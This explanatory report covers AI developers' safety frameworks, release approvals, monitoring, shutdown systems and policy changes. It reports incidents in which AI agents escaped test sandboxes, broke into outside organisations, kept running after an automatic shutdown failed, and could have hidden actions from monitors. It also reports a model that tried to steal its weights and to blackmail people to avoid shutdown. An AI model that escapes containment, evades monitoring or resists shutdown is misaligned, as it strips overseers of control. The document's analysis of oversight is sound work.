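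If Anthropic determines that an internally deployed model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed, its policy requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days of that determination, not of the day staff begin using the model. In its next Risk Report, Anthropic then reviews whether the decision to deploy still looks reasonable. This review could help the company learn from a mistake, but apart from internal approval, the policy contains no test that the model must pass before staff start using it.

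### The release decision

OpenAI prepares two documents before it releases a model like this one. A Capabilities Report gives the test results used to judge whether the model has crossed a threshold. If the model has, a Safeguards Report describes the ways severe harm could happen, which safeguards address each of them, how well they work, and how much risk remains.

The second report replaced OpenAI's earlier practice of rerunning its capability tests on the model with safeguards in place. The company calls that approach "flawed". Refusals can hide an ability that a jailbreak would bring out. OpenAI now assesses each safeguard separately, for example by measuring how much effort testers need to get past it.

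Google DeepMind also requires an assessment of the remaining risk. For a model at a critical level, it requires a safety case as well, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A small deployment to trusted testers may go ahead without the full capability assessment if the relevant reviewers accept the risk.

When Anthropic publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis of the new model's risks. It does not set a separate standard for each release. It uses its Risk Reports, which cover all its public models together, to assess whether the benefits justify the risks.

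Rivals' behaviour can also affect the decision. Google may count a risk as smaller if a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards is already on the market. OpenAI may relax its requirements if it confirms that another developer has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must announce the change, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

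### Anthropic's four layers of monitoring

After release, a company has to find the few people trying to misuse a model among very many ordinary users. In October 2024, Anthropic described its approach as four layers, each meant to catch misuse that gets past the one before. These were "non-binding" plans for a system it was still building. Version 3.4 is firmer, because Anthropic now plans to keep or improve its ASL-3 safeguards.

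Access controls determine which safeguards apply to which users. Most people get the standard safeguards, but these might block answers that a biosecurity laboratory needs. Anthropic therefore planned to check whether such an organisation was trustworthy and its purpose beneficial before adjusting the safeguards for it.

Classifiers then screen the conversation as it happens. One checks the user's request, and another checks the model's answer. The second updates its score as the model writes, so the system can stop a dangerous answer partway through. These classifiers have to be fast because users are waiting.

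Anthropic can also review the model's output a second time, more slowly, and use more computing power because nobody is waiting for the result. In its example, a small and cheap model, Claude 3 Haiku, scans the text and passes anything suspicious to the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The review can reveal patterns that the fast classifiers missed, but by then the user may already have the answer.

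The last layer is a rapid response to new jailbreaks, which may be found through the slower review or the bug bounty programme. Staff patch the weakness, or adjust the model's instructions if they can't patch it immediately, and refer difficult cases to human reviewers. They also retrain the fast classifiers on the new attack so that it is less likely to work again.

Like other filters on a company's own service, the four layers offer no protection once someone has stolen the weights. They are also designed to detect misuse by customers, so they help little when a model misbehaves in a test before it has customers.

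The other two frameworks are less detailed. OpenAI gives examples of measures, such as blocking unsafe requests, banning users and contacting law enforcement, and suggests measuring how long staff take to fix a known jailbreak. It says these examples are not a definitive checklist. Google DeepMind uses monitoring results, including incident reports, to decide whether to revise its safety case and safeguards.

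### When Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, so the next one after the August 2026 report was due between November 2026 and February 2027. This schedule does not depend on model releases, whereas a company publishes a system card with a new model.

Each report describes the company's models and activities on a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic released a model the day after that date, a full Risk Report might not cover it for about seven months, because the current report could take up to 30 days to come out and the next would follow six months later. The separate analysis of significantly more capable models is meant to cover this period. Anthropic decides what counts as significant, however, so a smaller upgrade could still be released without that analysis.

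Between reports, Anthropic must either follow the safeguards it has described or record where it departed from them. It usually records these departures in the next report, so readers may learn about a temporary lapse months later.

### Incidents and withdrawal

The frameworks give staff little instruction on what to do if something goes wrong after release. Anthropic's policy has no section on incident response. OpenAI's security controls require it to detect and respond to incidents, and its internal advisers can consider urgent risks through a fast track. In the same version of its framework, however, OpenAI gave lower priority to safety drills, saying that continuous testing of its safeguards was more durable. Google DeepMind aims to share information with governments if a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

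None of the three frameworks identifies an event that would oblige the company to withdraw a model. A company that runs its model as a service can usually switch it off, but the frameworks don't specify how bad the evidence would have to be before it must do so, or how long it could keep the service running while it investigated.

### The incidents of July 2026

The July 2026 incident happened before release, the stage for which the frameworks offered the least. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their controls and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents gained internet access, exploited security weaknesses and reached a limited amount of private data, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. OpenAI called the incident the most severe of its kind so far.

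The model escaped from its sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to contain it, and OpenAI wasn't monitoring it. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Such underestimation is a serious problem for any framework that relies on forecasts to decide when stronger protection should begin.

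OpenAI warned in its April 2025 framework that a model with strong cyber abilities and the capacity to act alone for long periods might get around sandboxes and monitoring, and so undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. But the framework tied its safeguards against misalignment to large-scale internal deployment, and a model still being tested may not count as deployed. Testing can be especially risky because evaluators deliberately use versions that rarely refuse and give them powerful tools.

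On 30 July Anthropic, too, disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Meta has also disclosed that models reached real organisations during evaluations. Similar failures at three developers suggest a weakness in how the industry tests models, not just in one company's engineering.

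The known damage falls far short of the mass deaths or huge losses the frameworks are meant to prevent. But the incidents involved the same containment and monitoring that a company would rely on with a more dangerous model.

### The training pauses

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for about two weeks on models it meant to deploy. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards behaviour that succeeds. OpenAI also paused its largest frontier training run and restarted it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

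OpenAI introduced new monitoring at the same time. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token, a small unit of text, and are meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. Constantin reports that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power OpenAI needs. OpenAI made the monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as its Sol model. An OpenAI spokesperson said that customers would not pay for it directly, but the cost still gives a company with less cautious rivals a reason to monitor less.

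To check whether the monitoring would have helped in July, OpenAI replayed the agents' recorded activity with the new safeguards running. In the replay, the system alerted the security team around 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test itself on an incident it had already studied, and an early alert helps only if something then stops the model.

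On 20 September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error during training and gained limited access to the internet. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and an employee began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). Forkast is the only source for the length of the delay, but TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports that the shutdown failed.

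OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again, although its April 2025 framework did not require a pause after an incident. Under that framework, evidence that safeguards aren't working leads only to a review of whether they are sufficient. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI later described the pause as a competitive sacrifice made without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards.

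OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, ending the September pause, after it had cut its training systems off from the internet and set teams of AI agents to look for ways out. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it had fixed, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports.

In a pilot review earlier in 2026, two outside evaluators, METR and the safety research group Redwood Research, had also found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published their findings on 22 October.

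As part of its response, Anthropic also stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its August 2026 post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It separately delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, but told TechCrunch that this decision was unrelated to any safety incidents, InfoCom reports.

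### Stopping a model and disclosing an incident

OpenAI has since built a central system, called Control Room, for stopping models during research. Each experiment has its own identifier, and the software running a model must get permission from Control Room before it produces an answer. If staff or an automated monitor stops the experiment, Control Room refuses permission. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that output ends within 35 seconds of the decision.

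If Control Room breaks down, frontier research models stop working until it recovers. This is a sensible response to a shutdown mechanism that failed in September, because the model now needs continuing permission to run. OpenAI also checks for models running outside the system, the obvious way this design could fail.

OpenAI also changed its disclosure rules in September. Any employee can now report suspected misaligned behaviour for its safety and alignment teams to review. The company promises to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Complicated cases, especially ones involving other organisations, can take longer.

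OpenAI had reason to set deadlines. According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, it had acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders reported them, and officials knew its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI said the wiki episode was not a security incident. The new scheme covers behaviour that falls short of a breach, but OpenAI still decides which track each case belongs on. By late October it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

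### Safety cases for training and the unpublished rewrite

OpenAI's requirements for training are now close to those Google DeepMind sets before release. It has introduced safety cases, and any research task in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety justification. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. Under the April 2025 framework, most of the work of showing that safeguards were good enough came shortly before release.

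The evidence that a model is safe should differ by stage. During research, OpenAI does not yet trust the model's alignment, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. As the model gains wider access, the argument for its safety has to depend more on how it behaves. OpenAI now monitors all internal deployments that use tools, which closes part of the gap that the July incident exposed.

A safety case for training is harder to write than one for release because the model keeps changing, so a case that is sound at the start of a run may not hold a few weeks later. The requirement for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training partly addresses this, but the value of that evidence depends on whether the model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested.

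OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework, because the document mostly dated from December 2023 and no longer suited its systems. It appears not to have published the new version by early December 2026. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it rated its Astra model Critical for cyber ability on 1 September.

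OpenAI has described many of its new practices in blog posts in the meantime, but the posts don't make clear which practices it has committed to keep. The published framework still requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model rated Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

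## Who decides inside the company and who can change the rules

OpenAI needed no outside permission to start rewriting its Preparedness Framework, and neither would any other company that wrote its rules voluntarily. A framework's effect therefore depends a good deal on the people who apply it. At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, executives normally make the final decision on a release. Boards and committees mostly advise them, review the decision, or hear about it later.

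### Final approval at Anthropic

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), specialists at the company assess each risk and draft the Risk Report. Colleagues then look for weak methods, gaps in the reasoning and missing evidence, and the company usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead with any development or release that depends on it.

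They then send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint some of the company's directors. Neither the board nor the trust has to approve an ordinary Risk Report, so neither can formally block a release at this point. The board could still intervene, because it can replace the chief executive, but only on its own initiative.

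The Responsible Scaling Officer has more direct power, since the job includes approving decisions to develop or deploy a model. A refusal should be enough to stop a release, although the policy has no procedure for a disagreement with the chief executive. The officer also interprets the policy, oversees its resources, checks major contracts against it, and receives reports of breaches. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, took over the post in October 2024.

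Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) includes an archived goal to audit the alignment of new internal models. Under that goal, the officer "can (and usually will)" let staff use a model temporarily before the audit is finished. Anthropic would then complete the audit and seek a second approval within a reasonable period.

The board and the trust each have a veto in one situation. Anthropic may conclude that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but want to go ahead because rivals' models would create much of the danger anyway, which it calls a marginal risk analysis. If this analysis plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. The report must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its competitors', set out the benefits of continuing, and list what the company has done to alert the public and press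 for regulation.

These veto points are the policy's strongest check on a decision to proceed, but a report that finds the risk low in absolute terms doesn't trigger them, so executives in a hurry would have a reason to prefer that finding. thezvi listed the veto points among the parts of version 3.0 that matter most. He was much less impressed by the rest, because Anthropic both promises to make a good argument and decides what counts as one.

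Staff provide a less formal check. At least 200 employees must receive the complete Risk Report, and they can object if they think the public version leaves out too much. Until July 2026, the complete report went to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic narrowed the group because its staff was growing and some of the evidence was very sensitive. The smaller group may still be large enough to spot a misleading omission, but the company now has more say over who is in it.

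### Final approval at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff, reviews the Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report to assess whether a model has reached a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. It then makes a recommendation. Under the April 2025 Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or someone they designate makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk. The group's approval is not required, unlike that of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer.

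OpenAI's board has more formal power than Anthropic's over an ordinary release. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different one. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its agreement with Delaware's attorney general preserved the committee's authority to halt a release. But the committee can use that authority only if it learns about a problem in time, and it depends largely on the company's staff for information.

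Google DeepMind relies on internal councils. Under the February 2025 version of its framework, a plan for responding to a dangerous ability needed approval from bodies "such as" its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, or Google's Trust and Safety Compliance Council. In 2025, co-founder Shane Legg led the first council, and chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim co-chaired the second. A council could presumably block a plan by withholding approval. But under this wording Google could choose which council to ask, and nobody outside Google had a vote.

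### Reporting a breach

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in October 2024, it also published a list of times it hadn't fully complied with the first version. It had completed evaluations three days late, left out some elicitation techniques, replaced autonomy tasks without amending the policy, and run tests that weren't designed to establish the required buffer. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

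The company deserves some credit for disclosing its lapses, because outsiders would probably never have noticed a three-day delay. But it dealt with most of them by changing the rules. It doubled the interval between evaluations to six months, clarified the text on autonomy tasks, and acknowledged in the new policy that it couldn't predict the buffer confidently. The exception was the missing elicitation techniques, for which it mainly changed its practice, by tracking such gaps systematically.

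Anthropic concluded that its policy needed more flexibility and that it had to track compliance better. It may be right about flexibility, since it believed the delay had improved its tests. But a company that can relax a rule after missing it will rarely be in breach for long, because it can change the rule instead of complying.

Anthropic staff can now report suspected breaches anonymously or under their own names. They can choose among several recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, protect the person who reported from retaliation, and give the board quarterly updates on all reports, including those it could not substantiate. It must promptly notify the board of a substantiated breach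 that poses a material safety risk, but it can choose whether to tell the public.

Anthropic introduced an updated noncompliance policy internally in February 2026 and published it in March. The update added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach. That should help with a policy whose terms are often open to interpretation, because an employee may be unsure whether a questionable decision breaks it.

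These protections are narrower than a general whistleblowing policy. AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, found that the published document covered only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic handled other misconduct and legal violations under policies it had not yet published. Research partners and outside evaluators could apparently also use the reporting channel, which runs on a commercial service called NAVEX.

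Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. About once a year, it must commission an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review could find that an evaluation was late, but it would not assess whether the company reached the right conclusion about a model.

### How Anthropic's policy has changed

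Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The trust therefore can't veto a change. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the October 2024 version, in which the company promised to update the public text before any change took effect. Version 3.4 also allows publication on the effective date, so outsiders may get no advance notice. Anthropic has issued nine versions, five of them between February and July 2026.

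| Version | Effective date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First policy, based on AI Safety Levels |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | More flexible tests and safeguards, wider duties for the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New threshold for help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes, separate levels for automated AI research |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrower ASL-3 security standard |
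| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | End of the pause commitment, introduction of Risk Reports and Roadmaps |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated research, explicit freedom to pause when the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | New powers for the trust over external review |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for new kinds of weapon, revised rules for analyses of individual models |
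| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Narrower access to complete Risk Reports, public disclosure of each redaction |

The October 2024 rewrite reduced the board's involvement in testing because, Anthropic said, its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the rewrite also narrowed the aim of the security rules from "containment", which included the risk that a model might copy itself out of the company's systems, to security alone. This made little difference to the ASL-3 requirements at the time, but the July 2026 incidents, in which agents got out of test environments, were a kind of failure related to containment.

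In May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote to narrow the range of insiders covered by its ASL-3 security standard. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. After the change, it excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised.

Anthropic first activated ASL-3 safeguards later that month, so it had loosened the standard just before it had to meet it. It explained the change partly by saying that jailbreaks were a more likely route to biological misuse than theft of the model's weights. It added that the danger from automated AI research came mainly from AI systems sabotaging work inside the company, which does not require stealing the weights. These reasons may be sound, but the timing makes it hard to tell whether the threat analysis or the approaching deadline prompted the change.

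The April 2026 revision gave the trust more power. The trust can now request an external review of all or part of a Risk Report, and Anthropic must arrange one, although it may keep the review private. Anthropic needs the trust's approval for the choice of reviewers but only has to consult the board. Previously, the policy required a review only for a heavily redacted report on a model that had crossed the threshold for automated research. The trust can therefore get an independent opinion on a model that the executives consider safe, but it can't force them to act on that opinion.

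### Why Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause

The most controversial change came in February 2026. Until then, the opening promise in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) implied that the company would pause whenever its safeguards were not ready.

Anthropic's main reason for dropping the commitment is a collective action problem. The public faces the combined risk from every developer's models, so one company may not reduce that risk much by stopping alone. If Anthropic paused while less careful rivals continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. Dangerous models might arrive almost as soon, and Anthropic would be less able to study them or influence how others handle them. Anthropic argues that a pause could therefore leave the world less safe, even if its own models became safer. The company accepts that this situation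 has not yet arisen but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

The old policy also assumed that reaching a threshold would produce clear evidence, which Anthropic had hoped to use to persuade governments and other companies to act. But its models approached thresholds without clearly crossing them. Quick biology tests and a long laboratory trial were both inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such a trial ended. Anthropic applied stronger safeguards as a precaution, but it could not make a strong case for industry-wide action. If it had paused on inconclusive evidence, others might have dismissed the pause as a false alarm and taken a later warning less seriously.

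Some of the higher safeguards may also have been impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND says its highest security level, meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible", and expects it to require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined its own higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose. Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

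Another concern was that the old policy discouraged honesty inside the company. A finding that a model had crossed a high threshold could have required very expensive safeguards or a pause, which, as GovAI explains, gave Anthropic an incentive not to make such a finding. A Risk Report carries no automatic penalty, so its writers should find it easier to say that a risk is high. Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, set out the company's reasoning in more detail and argued that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely". Kaplan similarly told Time magazine that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while its competitors continued.

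### The objections to dropping it

The collective action argument depends on a pause having little effect on anyone else. GovAI points out that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic thought the risks were serious, and could have prompted the coordination the company says it wants. A Risk Report that finds the risk too high but defends deployment anyway is unlikely to prompt the same reaction. GovAI also argues that if regulation is the only solution, Anthropic should push for it harder than it appears to. Any rival can make the same collective action argument, citing Anthropic as the competitor it has to keep up with.

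If the old policy pressured staff to find that models were below the thresholds, Anthropic's earlier findings to that effect deserve less confidence. This doesn't mean that any of them were wrong, but in February 2026, the month it rewrote the policy, the company was already describing its judgement on one threshold as more subjective than it would like.

Critics of the rewrite also object that some people had trusted Anthropic, or even chosen where to work, partly because they believed its promise to stop if its safeguards fell behind. It is hard to know how many did. But such a promise is useful to others mainly because it should hold when the company would rather not keep it. If Anthropic can withdraw the promise once it seems too burdensome, people who planned around it never had the assurance they thought they had.

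Defenders can reply that the promise was always conditional. According to GovAI, the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version set a much lower bar, under which Anthropic could weaken its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic also promised in that case to make a substantial effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

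This reply doesn't fully answer the objection. The exception was in a footnote, and GovAI concluded that Anthropic had given the impression that the commitment was binding and failed to correct it. Anthropic also removed the promise altogether instead of using the exception, and did so before the emergency described in the footnote had occurred. That may have been more open than waiting until it needed to break the promise, but people who had relied on the promise lost it sooner.

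### What Anthropic gave up and what it added

GovAI's analysis separates the safeguards Anthropic already had from those it had promised for the future. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections but gave up its implied commitment to pause and its outline of stronger safety levels for later models. It turned its commitment to protect model weights against theft by state-level attackers (RAND's level 4) into a recommendation for the whole industry. It also dropped its commitment to develop a detailed safety case once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, and it removed radiological and nuclear risks from the policy without explanation.

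In return, Anthropic introduced Risk Reports, which cover some internal models and explain why the company decided to proceed. GovAI knew of no other frontier developer that did this in a structured way. Anthropic also began publishing a list of safety goals with target dates and promised to try to match a competitor's safeguards if they work better and cost about the same.

The rewrite also lowered the safeguards Anthropic starts from for future models. Under the old policy, it began with strong safeguards and could lower them if its rivals did less. It now begins with weaker ones and raises them if its rivals do more or if it has a clear lead. When the evidence about rivals is unclear, the default is therefore now to go ahead rather than to be cautious.

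GovAI's first reaction to the new policy was negative, but it became more positive after looking at the details, partly because it had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. Anyone who thought the old promise to pause was more likely to work would see a greater loss, because published reports don't stop a release. thezvi thought the new policy contained almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models. GovAI suggested two that Anthropic could easily have added, neither of which is in version 3.4: minimum staffing for its safety goals, and board approval before it deploys models above a certain level of ability.

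### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets dated goals that are meant to create some of the internal pressure that once came from the threat of a pause. Many of the goals need several departments to cooperate, and a public deadline gives staff a reason to treat that work as urgent. Anthropic calls the goals ambitious but achievable, and says they are not hard commitments. It can change them, but it promises to try not to weaken a goal simply because it failed to meet it.

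Anthropic keeps a public log of changes to the Roadmap, so readers can compare the goals it set in February with what it had done by 19 October (Anthropic, 2026). The clearest success was in finding jailbreaks. Anthropic tested its automated system on eight questions against each of three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and equalled it in the other. It took one or two days, while the human participants took weeks or months.

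Anthropic wanted to build a small version of its research environment under extreme security, with isolated networks and equally strong physical protection. In May, it postponed the first phase from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on more general security improvements. In October, it reported that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the goal, although it had put little work into the physical protection. Anthropic set the deadline, moved it and judged the result itself, though its explanation for the delay is plausible.

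Anthropic completed an internal report on how changes to its data retention could help it detect misuse. It had promised to then either set a new goal or announce that it wouldn't, and it chose not to set one. It said it was already working on a major data retention project and that other internal processes would provide enough pressure. This met the literal terms of the promise but left the public without a deadline for the work that followed.

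The alignment goal had the weakest outcome. Anthropic had planned to check its training data systematically against Claude's Constitution, its published description of how its models should behave, and to test its alignment arguments thoroughly. It published fewer tests using deliberately misaligned models than it had intended, and it stopped routine checks of the training data because they had found nothing that existing reviews were missing. In October, it retired the goal while it considered a replacement.

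As a result, the October Roadmap has no dated goal for alignment, one of the four areas that the policy says Roadmaps will cover. The five remaining goals concern security, automated investigations of misuse, monitoring of AI development inside the company, and two policy proposals. One of those proposals is about slowing or otherwise managing the pace of AI development, and Anthropic must publish it by 15 January 2027 or explain why it decided not to.

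The Roadmap has helped outsiders see where Anthropic changed course, though it may put less pressure on the company than the old policy did. Missing a goal may embarrass executives, but it doesn't stop them from training or releasing a model.

### Competitor clauses

A competitor clause makes a company's safeguards depend on what its rivals do. OpenAI can use its clause only after another developer has released a dangerous model, and it must announce the decision, so outsiders would at least know that it had lowered its standard.

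Google DeepMind, and Meta under the framework that METR examined in 2025, can take rivals' models into account earlier than OpenAI can, when they assess the risk. Either company could conclude that its model poses little extra danger because a rival has a similar one, whereas OpenAI has to acknowledge a danger and then justify weaker protection.

Anthropic's clauses mainly describe when the company will do more. Two of the three situations they cover involve "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research.

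- **Anthropic has a clear lead.** If it has such a model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will follow soon, it must be able to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it can, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Every relevant competitor is careful.** If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection. It will delay its own work until it does.
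- **One competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could introduce something similar at comparable or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but it won't necessarily delay a model.

These clauses have mattered more since Anthropic declared the threshold for automated research met in November 2026, but they leave out what may be the most likely situation. If two rivals, one careful and one careless, are a few months behind Anthropic, the first clause doesn't apply because Anthropic has no clear lead, and the second doesn't apply because one rival is careless. The third might lead Anthropic to copy an inexpensive safeguard from the careful rival, but none of the clauses would require it to wait. This is close to the situation Anthropic used to justify dropping the pause. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but doesn't commit to it.

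The two clauses that can require a delay also depend on evidence that Anthropic may not be able to get. A rival might use its most capable model only internally, and it has little reason to tell Anthropic how well it protects that model. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether a clause applies. It must delay only when it has clear or strong evidence, so secrecy among competitors makes a delay less likely.

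One company's clause can also affect another's. If one developer releases a model with weak filters, Google could treat the risk from its own similar model as smaller, and OpenAI could lower its safeguards to slightly above that developer's level. A fourth company could then cite OpenAI's new level to justify weakening its own safeguards. Standards could fall across the industry even if every company followed its framework. Anthropic's promise to copy a competitor's better safeguards could raise standards, but it applies only when they would cost Anthropic no more than they cost the competitor, so it does little to spread protections that are expensive for everyone.

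## What happened when models reached the thresholds

The frameworks rely on a company being able to tell when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI have both found this difficult, and several of their most important decisions were about models that may have crossed one.

| When | Model | Threshold | Finding | What the framework required | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
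| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Significant help with known weapons for people with basic technical training | Anthropic could not rule it out | ASL-3 safeguards | Released the model with ASL-3 safeguards |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Full automation of entry-level AI research | Not crossed, but increasingly hard to rule out | Nothing further, on that finding | Published a report on the risk of sabotage |
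| August and September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical cyber ability | "Cannot rule out", then crossed | A halt to development until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards | Paused some internal work, then released the model with limits on its cyber abilities |
| November 2026 | No current model | AI doubles the pace of AI progress | Met, on the basis of forecasts | Plans for monitoring, security and testing, but no pause | Disclosed the finding in a share filing and promised a report |

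### Claude Opus 4 and the weapons threshold

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 and applied its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. It had concluded that it could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it had not established that the model could do this.

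The evidence was mixed. In the model's system card, Anthropic reported "substantially increased risk in certain parts of the bioweapons acquisition pathway", as Newman, Raman and colleagues recount in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (2025). Someone who wants a weapon has to complete every step, so help with some steps may not make the hardest one any easier. But a company that sees large gains in some steps can't safely assume that the model won't help with the rest.

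Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, then in force, required the company to show that a model was far enough below the threshold. If it couldn't, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold, and then check that the model didn't need the next level of protection as well. The decision on Opus 4 was a precaution, as people often describe it, but the policy required it.

This is the best example so far of a threshold working as intended, because doubt about the model led to more protection. But it wasn't a severe test, because the safeguards were ready on the day of release and Anthropic never had to choose between launching a product and keeping its promise to pause. Anthropic had also loosened the security standard eight days before the release.

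Some of the most worrying behaviour in the system card did not affect the decision. In tests, Opus 4 sometimes tried to steal its own weights or to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. Anthropic judged this was not a major new risk. The company's thresholds at the time measured what a model could do, so its willingness to do harm could not trigger stronger protection by itself.

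That spring, Google also reported that one of its models was approaching a threshold. Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, released in March 2025, was good enough at helping with serious cyberattacks to pass what Google called an "early warning alert threshold". The alert is meant to give the company time to prepare before a model reaches the critical capability level.

Newman and colleagues concluded from these cases that society had to learn to refuse some AI releases. They also objected that private companies alone were deciding what was "safe enough", and wanted governments, academics and civil society to help set and oversee the thresholds. The decision on Opus 4 partly addresses their first point, since a threshold can lead to a release with better protections instead of no release. It doesn't address the second, because Anthropic wrote the threshold, ran or commissioned the tests, and judged the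 results.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the sabotage report

In March 2025, Anthropic divided its threshold for automated AI research into two levels. A model reached the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level AI research. The higher level concerned a dramatic increase in how fast models improve.

If a model reached the lower level, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from the model pursuing misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them. This partly filled the gap that Opus 4 had exposed, because Anthropic had to consider a model's aims as well as its abilities, though only once the model was capable enough.

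On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach the AI R&D-4 threshold, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently. It had noted the same difficulty in the system card for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5.

Anthropic did not want to rely only on that judgement. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. These reports examine whether a model might secretly undermine the work people give it, and how much harm could result. Anthropic published the external version of its Opus 4.6 report with the announcement.

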